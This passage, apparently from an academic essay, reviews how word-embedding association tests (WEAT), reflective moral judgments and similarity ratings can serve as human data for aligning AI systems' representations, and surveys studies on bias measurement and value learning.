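The WEAT keeps the IAT's word lists and its relative form, in which two groups and two attributes yield one number, but it has no participants or reaction times. Caliskan and colleagues call it only "loosely analogous" to an IAT that averages over a population. They say it is roughly like measuring the mean association of everyone who wrote the text, without being able to see how the writers differ. The writers also don't represent any particular population. Someone who has posted a thousand pages counts for far more than someone who has posted one, and people who never write online aren't counted.

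The IAT's best-known weakness is that one person's scores shift between sittings. The WEAT has no direct counterpart to this problem, because running the same test twice on the same vectors gives the same effect size. For the WEAT, reliability means that the result holds when the text, program or word list changes.

In the table, the gender effects are nearly the same in both embeddings, but the effect for African American and European American names falls by more than half, and the one for age disappears. Caliskan and colleagues point out that many of the names are rare in the smaller news collection, which makes their vectors noisier. In *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language*, Charlesworth, Yang, Mann and colleagues (2021) later examined more than 65 million words from conversations, books, films and television, including speech by and for children. They also found gender stereotypes,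 consistently across these sources, both for work and home and for over 600 personality traits and 300 occupations.

Doubts about what an association means do carry over to text. The doctor's .7 for woman and family did not show what she believed about them. Similarly, one person may write that women belong at home, another that nobody should tell women to stay at home, and a reporter that most of the women were at home when the storm came. All three sentences put "women" near "home" and add to the same count.

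People also write text deliberately and can revise it before they publish it. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) argues on grounds like these that the WEAT measures a joint effect of explicit and implicit bias. If so, a model trained on text learns a mix of two human representations that a developer might want to keep separate.

Some evidence suggests that word patterns in text reflect people's implicit associations more than their explicit judgments. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, describe earlier work on words such as "cause" and "restore". People rate both words as neutral when asked directly, but on implicit tasks they show negative associations with "cause" and positive ones with "restore". The implicit responses match usage in text, where writers mostly use "cause" with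 bad things (damage, chaos, illness) and "restore" with good ones (peace, health). It is less clear whether this extends to women and careers, because people have long argued in print about women's work, and the text includes those arguments, whereas hardly anyone argues about the word "cause".

Apsel and Jones take the success of embeddings as support for the view that implicit bias comes from ordinary statistical learning, in which the mind tracks which things occur together. Caliskan and colleagues had gone further and suggested a new null hypothesis. They argued that before explaining a prejudiced decision by someone's explicit views or by an institution, researchers should check whether the person simply absorbed the pattern with the language. The WEAT results make this explanation possible but can't establish it, because text and IAT scores would also match if people write what they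 already associate, or if both the text and the associations reflect a world in which most nurses are women.

### Rare names and short lists

The main mathematical criticism of the WEAT came two years after the *Science* paper. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) showed that the test can indicate bias in a word that has none, because of how common the attribute words are.

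Their argument concerns the step where cosine similarity ignores length. In GloVe and the usual form of word2vec, the inner product of two vectors (the top of the cosine formula) reflects how often the two words occur together. A vector's length depends on how common its word is. Suppose that "door" occurs with "male" and "female" in just the same way, so that its inner product with each is 2. By the definition that Ethayarajh and colleagues use, it is then unbiased. Let the vector for "door" have length 2. If "male" and "female" differ in frequency, their vectors will differ in length, say 4 and 5. The cosines are

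$$\frac{2}{2\times 4}=.25\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{2}{2\times 5}=.20$$

and "door" gets a score of .05 towards "male" purely because one attribute word is more common than the other. The proof assumes vectors that reproduce the co-occurrence statistics perfectly, which real ones only approximate. Ethayarajh and colleagues add that the problem often goes unnoticed with gender, since "man" and "woman" or "boy" and "girl" are about equally frequent in most text. There is no such guarantee for lists of pleasant and unpleasant words.

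Word frequency also causes problems with the target words. *Regional Negative Bias in Word Embeddings Predicts Racial Animus* (2022) found that WEAT scores for different regions predicted each region's anti-Black bias, but only because the scores tracked how rare Black names were in the text. Embeddings tend to place common words nearer to positive ones. The paper concludes that the anti-Black bias it had detected in language was entirely an artifact. Greenwald and his co-authors had a similar worry about unfamiliar names in 1998.

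This doesn't prove that the 2017 result for names was also an artifact. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) repeated that test with much longer lists of attribute words and again found European American names closer to the positive words. But longer attribute lists don't fix the problem of rare names. That problem and the drop to .58 on Google News make the race result much harder to interpret than the gender results.

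The choice of attribute words can even reverse a result. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that "door" was more male than "curtain" when the attributes were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman". The effect size was 2 in both cases because only two words were compared. The standard deviation is then half the difference between their scores, so the result is always 2 or −2.

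They call these results highly significant because the permutation test gave $p=0$. That part of the criticism is weaker than it looks, because two words can be divided in only two ways. The formula can therefore return only 0 or .5, and a test that counted the real division would never go below .5. The tests of 2017 used between 6 and 32 target words per set, which makes such accidents much less likely. But "masculine" and "man" evidently don't pick out the same direction in the embedding, and longer lists involve many such choices between words.

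Translating the test shows how much can depend on the word lists. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) examined an existing Spanish version of the WEAT. Its nouns for mathematics and science (*ciencia*, *geometría*) and for the arts (*escultura*, *novela*) were almost all grammatically feminine. Words that share a grammatical gender lie closer together in an embedding, whatever people think about women and science, so the scores were misleading. The name Amy, from the English list, is ordinary in English but uncommon in Spanish, where it suggests the upper class. The researchers had to rebuild the lists, often replacing nouns with adjectives that have both a masculine and a feminine form.

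*A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) notes that the word lists are usually short and that many studies include no neutral words for comparison. Without neutral words, it is hard to tell whether a score is larger than two arbitrary sets of words would produce. Researchers also write the lists in advance, as they do for the IAT, so they find only the biases they thought to test for. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) therefore proposed a method that generates the tests automatically from the embedding.

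Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed replacing the WEAT with the relational inner product association. It takes pairs such as man–woman and male–female, finds the main direction in which the pairs differ, and measures how far each word's vector extends in that direction, without dividing by the vector's length. They used it to compare embeddings with the text they were trained on. On average, word2vec did not make most words more gendered than they were in the text, but it did so for words that already carried a gender stereotype, such as "nurse". An embedding may therefore exaggerate the associations a developer consults it for. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) points out that this measure also depends on word choice, because someone has to decide which words to pair and the decision can change the scores significantly.

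### Whether a WEAT score predicts a biased application

A stereotype in an embedding matters more if it affects the applications built on that embedding. In 2017 Caliskan and colleagues gave an example of a similar stereotype in Google Translate, which translated two Turkish sentences with the same gender-neutral pronoun as "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse". Many researchers later assumed that an embedding with a lower WEAT score would make the applications built on it fairer.

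Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested this assumption. They took embeddings from word2vec and from fastText, which also uses fragments of words, and produced many versions of each with weaker or stronger stereotypes. They built applications on every version and measured bias in both the embedding and the application. One application worked out whom a pronoun refers to, and its bias was the gap in performance between sentences that fit a stereotype about jobs and sentences that reverse it. The others detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets, and their bias was the gap in performance between groups of targets, such as men and women.

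No relationship between WEAT scores and bias in the application held across all the conditions. For pronouns, the correlation was moderate and positive with word2vec, but there was none with fastText. English hate speech showed no overall correlation, though one measure showed a positive correlation when the researchers had altered the finished vectors and a negative one when they had altered the text beforehand. For gender in Spanish, no condition gave a positive correlation. Even with unaltered vectors from the same English tweets, precision (the share of flagged tweets that really were hateful) was 10 points higher for abuse of men than for abuse of women with fastText, but 4 points lower with word2vec. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advised developers to stop using the WEAT to judge whether a model is biased, and to test the application itself.

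Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the two measures had mostly concerned different biases. One WEAT measures whether mathematics is closer to men and the arts to women, while the pronoun test is about physicians and secretaries, so there is no strong reason to expect the first to predict the second. Katô and Miyao took the words for each WEAT from the application's own test data. For the pronoun test, the targets were the stereotyped jobs and the attributes were "he", "him", "she" and "her". They added a comparison between tweets resembling African American English and tweets resembling White speakers' English.

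With the words matched, some correlations were moderate to high and others were still close to zero. The objection was therefore partly right, and Kurdi and colleagues' results for the IAT also depended on such a match. But the WEAT still doesn't work as a general warning, because a developer can't tell beforehand whether the correlation for a given application will be moderate to high or close to zero. The way to find out is to test the application, and that test makes the WEAT score unnecessary as a warning.

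Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues still recommend the WEAT for describing human texts, which is close to its original use and is the use relevant to the association target. Researchers can use a well-built WEAT to learn something about what is associated with women in a body of writing, but the score is a poor predictor of what a system will do with that association.

### The test in 2025 and 2026

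Most of these studies concern embeddings that give each word one fixed vector. In a large language model, a word's vector changes with the sentence around it and from layer to layer, so there is no single cosine between "woman" and "family". Researchers first adapted the WEAT by placing its words in sentences with as little content as possible and comparing the vectors for whole sentences. Lin and Li (2025), in their survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, treat both methods as early steps. They report that the many layers of newer models are hard to interpret, and that prompting a model and scoring its answers predicts its behaviour on tasks better than testing its vectors does. Researchers have therefore shifted towards prompts, while often keeping the IAT's categories and its relative form.

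Work on the original method continues on a smaller scale. In many embeddings, the vectors crowd into a few directions, so even unrelated words can have a high cosine. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) proposes whitening the vectors before the test, which evens out their spread in all directions. Whitening changes the cosines between words even though their use in the text has stayed the same, so a researcher who reports how closely an embedding connects women with family also has to report whether the vectors were whitened.

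## What makes a judgment endorsed, and how to obtain one

Researchers can estimate people's associations from reaction times or from text without asking anyone's opinion. They can't get an endorsed judgment this way, because the person has to think the matter over first. Suppose the doctor says, after a minute's thought, that women belong with family no more than men do. A developer who wants to use her answer still has to decide whether a minute was long enough, whether she knew the relevant facts, and whether she would say the same next month. John Rawls set out conditions of this kind in 1951, and moral philosophers still mostly work with a version of them.

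### Which judgments count

Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, sought principles for settling conflicts between people's interests and planned to test them against the judgments of competent people. He defined a competent judge as someone who is at least normally intelligent, knows the ordinary facts of life and the facts of the case, is open to evidence and aware of their own prejudices, and can imagine other people's interests as if they were their own. He left the judge's moral opinions out of the definition because, if only people who accepted a principle counted as competent, their agreement would not be evidence for it.

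Even competent people sometimes judge badly, so he added seven conditions for a considered judgment:

1. The judge is immune from all reasonably foreseeable consequences of the judgment, such as punishment for deciding one way.
2. The judge does not stand to gain from it in any immediate and personal way.
3. The case involves an actual conflict of interests, which excludes hypothetical cases. Preferably it is also not especially difficult and is likely to come up in ordinary life.
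4. The judge has inquired carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair opportunity to state their side.
5. The judge feels certain of the judgment.
6. The judgment is stable, meaning there is evidence that competent judges have decided similar cases in the same way at other times and places.
7. The judge did not reach it by consciously applying ethical principles, though it may follow a long period of reflection.

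The ban on applying principles prevents another circle, since a judgment that someone deduces from a principle will automatically agree with it.

The stability condition is stricter than a developer needs. If a third of competent judges decided a type of case one way, a third decided it the other way and the rest couldn't say, Rawls would count none of their judgments. That makes sense for someone who wants principles that everybody can accept. But the doctor can endorse a view that an equally careful colleague rejects, so a target built from her judgments only requires that her own answer lasts.

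*A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999; first published in 1971) gives a looser account. Rawls sets aside judgments that people make with hesitation or little confidence, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain. The person judging should have "the ability, the opportunity, and the desire to reach a correct decision".

Some philosophers object to discarding hesitant judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who also feels a weak, unclear pull towards equality. If only confident judgments count, that pull is discarded before the person has thought about it. This objection seems right for anyone collecting endorsed judgments, since the doctor's hesitation may be the first sign that she is about to change her mind. It is safer to record how confident she is than to exclude the judgments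 she is unsure of.

### Reflective equilibrium

A person's considered judgments can conflict with one another or with principles they accept. Suppose the doctor is sure that it is kind to give new mothers in her department fewer night shifts. She also accepts the principle that nobody should guess what colleagues want based on their sex, yet she has never thought of giving new fathers fewer shifts. She could drop the practice, weaken the principle, or start asking all new parents what they would like. Rawls called the end of this process reflective equilibrium, the state in which someone has adjusted their judgments and principles until they fit together.

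In the narrow version, the doctor considers only principles that already more or less match her judgments, and resolves the inconsistencies between them. In the wide version, she considers every principle she might plausibly adopt, along with all the relevant philosophical arguments, and her views may change radically. Rawls thought the wide version was the one that matters in moral philosophy, but doubted that anyone could achieve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the wide version "impossibly demanding" in its pure form.

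Rawls also left open whether each person has only one equilibrium, since the result may depend on the judgments they start from or the course their reflection takes. If the doctor would reach different conclusions after hearing the same arguments in a different order, she has several possible sets of endorsed judgments, and the way a developer questions her will determine which one she reaches. A developer can realistically collect only judgments that a person still holds after considering particular facts and arguments, so a dataset should record those facts and arguments too.

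### A procedure

A study that put these ideas into practice might go as follows for the doctor:

1. She answers privately whether women belong with family more than men do, and states how confident she is.
2. She reads the relevant facts, such as how many men and women in her profession work part-time and what reasons they give, along with the best arguments from people who disagree with her.
3. She has several days to think and can ask questions.
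4. The researcher shows her the original answer and asks whether she stands by it, would change it, or can't decide.
5. Some weeks later she answers again, with the questions in a different order and in different words.

A comparison group would answer at the same times without reading the material, so that a researcher could tell whether the material changed people's minds or their answers would have changed anyway. If the doctor's last two answers disagree, the dataset should record that she has no settled judgment on the question.

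The procedures in use each include only some of these steps.

### Ordinary ratings, repeated

The simplest procedure is to ask people a question and let them answer at their own pace. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested how stable such answers are. In the larger of its two studies, 82 people saw pairs of fictional patients who both needed the same kidney. The patients differed in the years of life they would gain, the number of elderly relatives who depended on them, their time on the waiting list, the hours they could work afterwards and their weight. Participants had up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs in each. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients' sides swapped and their features reordered.

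Nearly everyone agreed on three of those pairs, and people made their own usual choice on them at least 99% of the time. The other three were controversial, and people made their own usual choice on them 86% to 88% of the time.

To compare this with the IAT, take the pair that divided people most evenly (53% to 47%). If someone picks the same patient with probability $p$, two of their answers match with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. Averaged over people whose values of $p$ have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, this is

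$$1-2m(1-m)+2s^2 = 1-2(.864)(.136)+2(.144)^2\approx .81$$

So the same person gives the same answer about the kidneys roughly four times in five, compared with one in two if the answers were unrelated. The equivalent figure for someone who scores above the median on an IAT was two in three. The kidney judgments are therefore more stable, although people may have remembered some answers from a day or two earlier despite the shuffling.

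These were not reflective answers, however. The median response took between five and seven seconds. After each choice, a window showed participants which patient was about to get the kidney and let them go back. They did so in fewer than 2% of trials, even for the controversial pairs, yet they departed from their usual choice on those pairs 12% to 14% of the time. Asking people immediately whether they are sure evidently catches very few of the answers they would give differently on another day.

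*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins et al., 2025) reports a similar study of 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session. A person's models differed more when the sessions were further apart, so some people's way of deciding seems to have drifted. Some came to rely on fewer features of the patients, while others seemed to vary at random.

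Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI should match the earlier preference, the later one, both or neither. They think it should follow a change that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from tiredness, but they concede that little can be learned from choices alone about why people changed. More sessions help only a little. Suppose that over six sessions someone answers A three times and B three times. If the variation is random, all 20 possible orders are equally likely, and two of them (AAABBB and BBBAAA) have a single switch, so an apparent change of mind would occur by chance one time in ten.

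### Deliberative polls

A deliberative poll supplies the facts, opposing arguments and time that an ordinary rating lacks. Organisers survey a sample of the public, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to discuss the issues in small groups and put questions to experts. Then they repeat the survey.

The method can change people's views substantially. For *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), James Fishkin and colleagues brought together more than 500 American voters for a long weekend to discuss five national issues. The voters' policy views moved towards those of the other party much more than the views of a control group that answered the same questions without taking part, so the news or the passage of time is unlikely to explain the result. The comparison doesn't show whether the facts, the arguments or the company of pleasant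 strangers changed the voters' views, and only the first two are clearly reasons to think differently about a policy.

Organisers have recently applied the method to AI. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals from a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* compared their results with those of control groups. A month later, 503 people in India and the United States discussed how companies should use AI agents in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, which the lab helped to run. Stanford's centre on democracy and development (CDDRL) has announced a larger forum for 2026.

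These polls come closest to the procedure above, but their questions are about policy. A developer could use them to learn what people think an AI agent should be allowed to do, but would learn almost nothing about how people organise the concepts involved.

### Values by interview

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) doubted that opinions on contested questions were the right thing to collect, since many are slogans. They wanted to find the values underneath, meaning the things a person pays attention to when choosing because attending to them is part of living well.

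They recruited 500 people to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each person picked one of three difficult questions that a user might put to a chatbot. One question came from a Christian girl who was considering an abortion. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If someone answered with a slogan, GPT-4 might ask about a time they had lived by the value behind it and what they paid attention to at the time. It summarised the answers on a "values card", which the participant could edit. 97% of participants ended up with a card.

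GPT-4 then wrote short stories about fictional people who moved from one participant's value to another's. Each participant read three stories and decided whether the person in each had become wiser. If a majority agreed that the person had, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one for that kind of situation. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the best values for a situation, the researchers used PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, which gives a value a high score if arrows lead to it from other high-scoring values.

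The whole process took a median of 15 minutes. Participants later saw their own value beside one others had judged wiser and one others had judged less wise, and 89% agreed that theirs was fairly placed.

That is a high level of approval, and the arrows in the graph formed only one small cycle. But participants approved of the result after one short session, and nobody checked whether they would produce the same card a week later. The stories are a more serious problem. The researchers had GPT-4 write them so that each change would look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants heard the case for only one side. This fails Rawls's condition that everyone concerned should have a chance to speak. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people and that they don't know by how much. One way to find out would be to give half the participants a story in which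 someone moves in the opposite direction and see how many arrows remain.

Joe Edelman and others have since developed the approach. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes their 2025 distinction between "thin" values, which come with little or no justification, and "thick" ones, which include information about why they should count as norms. They argue that aligning a model with thin values can build in preferences that arose from manipulation, addiction or unequal power. Reflection may not remove such preferences. Li cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that people adapt what they want to what they can get. A nurse who has never seen a woman run a department might think for a week about applying to run hers and still sincerely prefer not to.

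### Problems that reflection may not fix

Researchers should check the judgments people give on reflection for noise, artifacts and predictive power, just as they should check the IAT. An obvious worry is that these judgments depend on wording. In a 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme had a certain outcome, and the other was a gamble with the same expected result. When the certain programme was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it, but only 22% did when it was described as letting 400 people die.

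Careful thought didn't remove this effect in a study of professional philosophers. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, gave them a version of the disease problem and some trolley problems, in which one person's death would save several others. The philosophers were as susceptible to wording and to the order of the cases as other academics were. Making people wait and encouraging them to consider other ways of describing the case didn't reduce either effect. The effects were no smaller among those who said they already had a stable opinion. A pause is therefore not enough to make a judgment independent of how the question is asked, so the procedure above varies the order and wording at the end.

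Reflection does more when people have an argument to reflect on. In *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene (2012) asked people about consensual sex between adult siblings, which most people condemn at once, and gave them either a strong or a weak argument in its defence. The strong argument was more persuasive, but only among people who had extra time to deliberate. Together with Fishkin's results, this suggests that people change their judgments because of facts and arguments, and that time helps them tell a good argument from a bad one.

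Pressure to give the approved answer is harder to detect. Participants in a group discussion learn which views the others find acceptable, and if they change their answers to fit, the change would look the same as persuasion in a before-and-after comparison. The academic clinicians' near-zero explicit race score would still be hard to interpret if they gave the same answers after a month of reading. Researchers could randomly assign people to give their final answers either anonymously or in front of the group, and treat any difference as a sign of pressure.

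Asking people for their reasons does little to show whether they endorse a judgment, because people can invent reasons. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) had people fill in a survey on moral questions, then secretly reversed the meaning of two of their answers. When they discussed the survey afterwards, 69% of participants missed at least one of the reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes before. Values cards are vulnerable to this problem because they depend on people's accounts of what they pay attention to. The procedure for the doctor has a similar weakness, since if she defends an original answer the researcher shows her, she might have defended a different answer just as readily.

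The last standard is whether the judgments predict what people do. Explicit measures of prejudice predicted behaviour about as weakly as the IAT did, and Li notes that the gap between attitudes and behaviour has been known since the 1930s. People don't always act on their attitudes, because circumstances constrain them or they trade one value off against another. The participants in the kidney studies will probably never allocate a kidney, so there is no behaviour to compare with their answers.

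Predicting behavior poorly counts less against an endorsed judgment than against an association, though. The doctor can sincerely believe that women and men are equally suited to research and still interrupt her female colleagues. It would count against her endorsement if the belief made no difference even when she had time and a free choice, for example when comparing two files to decide whom to recommend for a research post. Endorsed judgments should be compared with decisions of this kind, which also satisfy Rawls's condition that the case be real.

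### From verdicts to similarities

Even if these procedures worked perfectly, they would not produce the kind of data needed to measure representational alignment. They produce judgments about cases, policies or values, but an alignment score requires a number for how closely a person connects each pair of concepts.

A verdict limits those numbers but doesn't fully determine them. If the doctor concludes that women belong with family no more than men do, woman–family and man–family should be equal. If she concludes the same about careers, woman–career and man–career should be equal too. Four of the six values in her endorsed target are still open, and the .3s in the earlier table were one choice that satisfies both verdicts.

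Choices between cases have the same limitation. A researcher can use the kidney data to estimate how much priority a participant gives each patient. But two patients can get equal priority for different reasons, one because she has a family to support and the other because he has waited seven years, and the participant might not think of them as similar. An arrow in the moral graph means that one value is wiser than another in some situation, so it doesn't measure similarity either. The arrows are also sparse, since 100 arrows cover less than 3% of the 3,570 pairs among 85 values.

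A developer could instead ask people to reflect on similarities directly, but would need to word the question more carefully than usual. If the doctor were asked how close "woman" and "nurse" are, she could answer from the employment figures or from her view of who is suited to the job, so the developer would have to tell her which kind of closeness to rate.

It would also take too long. A hundred concepts form 4,950 pairs, and at 15 minutes each, the time the moral graph took, one person would need more than 1,200 hours. A faster plan is to use ordinary similarity ratings for most pairs, since pairs like copper and zinc don't need reflection, and keep the full procedure for pairs on which a person's fast and unhurried answers differ. With 50 such pairs, the reflection would take about 12 hours. But this plan would miss any pair on which the doctor's two answers agree, even if she would change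 them given a good reason.

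## How the choice of human data shapes what a model learns

Twelve hours of reflection on 50 pairs is a lot to ask of the doctor, and is worthwhile only if her answers change what a model does. They can, because a model that learns from a few examples applies what it learned to whatever it represents as similar. A model with her associations would therefore apply it to different cases than a model with her endorsed judgments would. Developers also train models to predict people's recorded behaviour, such as which posts they click on. Such quick behaviour may reflect associations that the person wouldn't endorse.

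### Similar acts get similar values

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, imagine a robot assistant whose owner penalizes it for stealing candy. The robot should learn to avoid other acts that the owner would consider harmful, without trying each one first. Which acts it avoids will depend on which it treats as similar to stealing candy.

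They analyse this with Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that predicts the value of a new item from the values of known items and gives more weight to similar ones. Suppose the robot has feedback on two acts, with values $y_0$ and $y_1$. Let $p$ be the similarity between those two acts, and let $c$ be the similarity of a new act to each of them, on a scale where every act has a similarity of 1 to itself. The prediction for the new act is

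$$\hat y=\frac{c\,(y_0+y_1)}{1+p}$$

The denominator grows with $p$ because two nearly identical acts provide little more evidence than one. If $c$ is 0, the prediction is 0, or neutral.

In this invented example, a model that monitors a shop's cameras has learned from correct feedback that stealing a phone and breaking a window each have a value of −1, and $p$ is .2. A man from a group that people stereotype as criminal is waiting at the entrance for a friend. If the model's similarities come from people's associations, $c$ might be .6, and the predicted value of his waiting is .6 × (−2)/1.2 = −1.0, as bad as the theft. If the similarities come from endorsed judgments, $c$ might be .12, and the same feedback leads to a prediction of −0.2.

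One correction doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the owner tells the model that the man's waiting has a value of 0, and then another member of the group stops at the entrance to wait for a bus. His waiting is as similar to the two offences as the first man's was, and its similarity to the first man's waiting is .7. With three examples to learn from, the same method predicts −.75 if it uses the association values and −.06 if it uses the endorsed ones. With the association values, the owner would have to keep correcting the model because it would keep treating harmless people almost like criminals.

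The prediction is less sensitive to $p$ than to $c$. Raising $p$ from .2 to .3 changes the prediction from −1.0 to about −.92, while raising $c$ from .6 to .7 changes it to about −1.17. Wynn and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the same pattern holds for larger sets of examples. Errors in the similarities between old and new items harm predictions more than equal errors in the similarities among old items. This matters for stereotypes because, in the invented case, they affect only the similarities between the offences and the new acts.

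### Fifty actions and ten values

Wynn and colleagues tested the idea on descriptions of 50 actions, such as refusing to pay a taxi driver or asking a police officer for directions. They had 200 people rate how similar the actions were. They had another 200 rate the actions from 0 to 100 on ten scales, which they call human values, with 20 people per scale.

For each of 20 language models, they then built a table of similarities between the actions. They asked four GPT models for ratings and used distances between the model's vectors for the others. They gave each table to a simple learning agent as its fixed representation. The agent could learn how good an action was, but couldn't change which actions it treated as similar.

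Each agent trained on 25 of the actions for 1,000 turns. On each turn, it chose from a random selection of ten and received a reward close to people's average rating of its choice. After training, it chose among the other 25 actions without further learning. The table shows how strongly an agent's average reward correlated with the alignment between its similarities and people's.

| Value | Training actions | New actions |
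|---|---|---|
| Morality | .36 | .63 |
| Integrity | .23 | .61 |
| Loyalty | .35 | .60 |
| Social status | .13 | .55 |
| Compassion | .33 | .53 |
| Popularity | .24 | .45 |
| Honesty | .08 | .41 |
| Fairness | .15 | .35 |
| Enjoyability | .31 | .23 |
| Difficulty | .13 | −.24 |

For most values, the correlation is higher for new actions, which an agent can judge only by their similarity to training actions. The results also fit the prediction that similarities between training and new actions matter most. The correlation for morality rose from .63 to .77 when Wynn and colleagues measured alignment only on pairs of one training action and one new action, and fell to .50 when they used only pairs of training actions.

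The exception is the result for difficulty, which Wynn and colleagues describe as not statistically significant for new actions. They suggest that how hard an action is depends too much on who is doing it.

A correlation across models could arise because some other factor makes better models both resemble people more and learn better. Wynn and colleagues partly ruled this out by gradually moving each model's similarities towards the human ones. The agents improved as the similarities moved, and since nothing else had changed, this is stronger evidence than the table.

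Wynn and colleagues also ran a control task in which the reward was the number of characters in an action's description. During training, an agent with similarities based on length earned an average of 80 on this task, compared with 70 for an agent with human similarities. When the reward was morality instead, the length-based agent earned 44 and the agent with human similarities earned 80. So the benefit of human similarities depends on what the agent is learning. The control worked less well with new actions, where the agent with human similarities did slightly better even at predicting length (48 against 44). Wynn and colleagues attribute this to a few unlucky splits between training and new actions.

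The evidence on safety during training is mixed. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, better-aligned agents took slightly more actions that people had rated below 50. Wynn and colleagues found that these were mostly rated just under 50, and that the same agents took far fewer actions rated near 0. This is probably a good trade-off, but the count of "bad" actions depends on the cutoff used.

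The effect was also much weaker when large language models chose the actions themselves in response to prompts. Across nine models, alignment correlated at .10 with reward and −.16 with the number of immoral actions. Most models averaged less than one immoral action, so they had little room to improve. A chatbot has already learned a great deal about right and wrong from its training, and a developer can't assume that changing its similarities would have as large an effect as it had on the simple agents.

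### What an association matrix would require

Each person in this experiment rated the similarity of 140 pairs of actions from 0 to 100. These ratings are explicit reports rather than speeded associations, but they aren't reflectively endorsed judgments either, because the survey gave people no facts or opposing arguments to consider. The actions also have little to do with the social groups that bias research usually concerns, so people's fast and considered answers may hardly differ on questions such as whether refusing to pay a taxi driver resembles stealing a quarter. The experiment supports the claim that a model's similarities affect what it learns, but it doesn't compare implicit associations with endorsed judgments as alignment targets.

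That comparison requires an association for every pair, but an IAT yields only one contrast. In the shop example, an IAT might compare the stereotyped group and another group on their associations with crime and with harmless behaviour. If both groups' similarity to crime fell by .48, the IAT result would be the same, even though $c$ would drop from .6 to .12 and the prediction would change from −1.0 to −0.2.

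Running more tests would not completely solve this. Fifty actions form 1,225 pairs, but even if a researcher could turn each action into an IAT category, the tests could supply only 1,175 independent contrasts. Adding the same amount to the association strength of every pair that includes a particular action leaves all the contrasts unchanged, so one quantity per action stays unknown. At five to ten minutes per test, one person would also need 98 to 196 hours to complete 1,175 tests.

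Speeded ratings are more practical. At two seconds per pair, someone could rate all 1,225 pairs in about 41 minutes. A researcher could include actions by members of different social groups, collect both speeded and reflective ratings of the same pairs, and train one set of agents on each type of rating. If the invented case is realistic, agents trained on speeded ratings should extend penalties to harmless acts by stereotyped people more often than agents trained on reflective ratings.

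But a table that mixes the two kinds of rating could be inconsistent. If two offences have a similarity of .2 to each other, no vector for a third act can have a similarity above about .77 to both. People's ratings can exceed such limits, so the researcher might have to adjust some of them, including ones that people had thought about carefully.

### Quick choices as training data

In the shop example the feedback was accurate, and the error came from the similarities. But feedback often consists of behaviour, and then the associations can enter through the feedback itself. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, study this in recommendation algorithms, which predict what people will choose and put it at the top of a list. They assume that someone clicks on an item with probability

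$$\Pr(\text{click})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u(1-b\,g)}}$$

where $u$ is how much the person values the item when choosing deliberately. The value of $g$ is 1 if the item comes from someone outside the person's own group and 0 if it doesn't, and $b$ is a bias that is larger when people choose quickly. An algorithm that learns only from clicks can't tell whether people ignored an item because of a low $u$ or a high $b$.

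The formula doesn't work for items that people usually ignore, because $u$ is then negative and the bias makes a click more likely. With $u=-1.5$, for example, a bias of .5 raises the probability from 18% to 32%. Replacing the exponent with $-(u-bg)$ fixes this and doesn't change the argument.

A ranking can also magnify a small bias. Suppose people click on 20% of posts from their own group and 18% of posts from other groups. An algorithm that ranks posts by predicted clicks, and has no other information to separate them, will place every post from a person's own group above every post from other groups.

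Agan and colleagues tested the effect of speed by having 981 Americans choose four films from a list of 42. Each film had a review under a randomly assigned name that suggested the reviewer's race and gender. About half the participants had 15 minutes and read that this was plenty of time. The others had five minutes, with a clock counting down in milliseconds. The researchers counted a reviewer as part of a participant's own group if the two shared a race or gender.

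In the paper's regression, participants with plenty of time chose films from own-group reviewers 0.9 percentage points more often than other films, a difference that could be due to chance. For participants in a hurry, the difference was 3.0 points. (The paper's text gives these figures as 1.4 and 3.1.) The researchers then trained one algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones, and used both to rank films for participants whose choices were left out of the training data. The algorithm trained on hurried choices ranked own-group films 2.7 places higher on average, and the other ranked them about one place higher.

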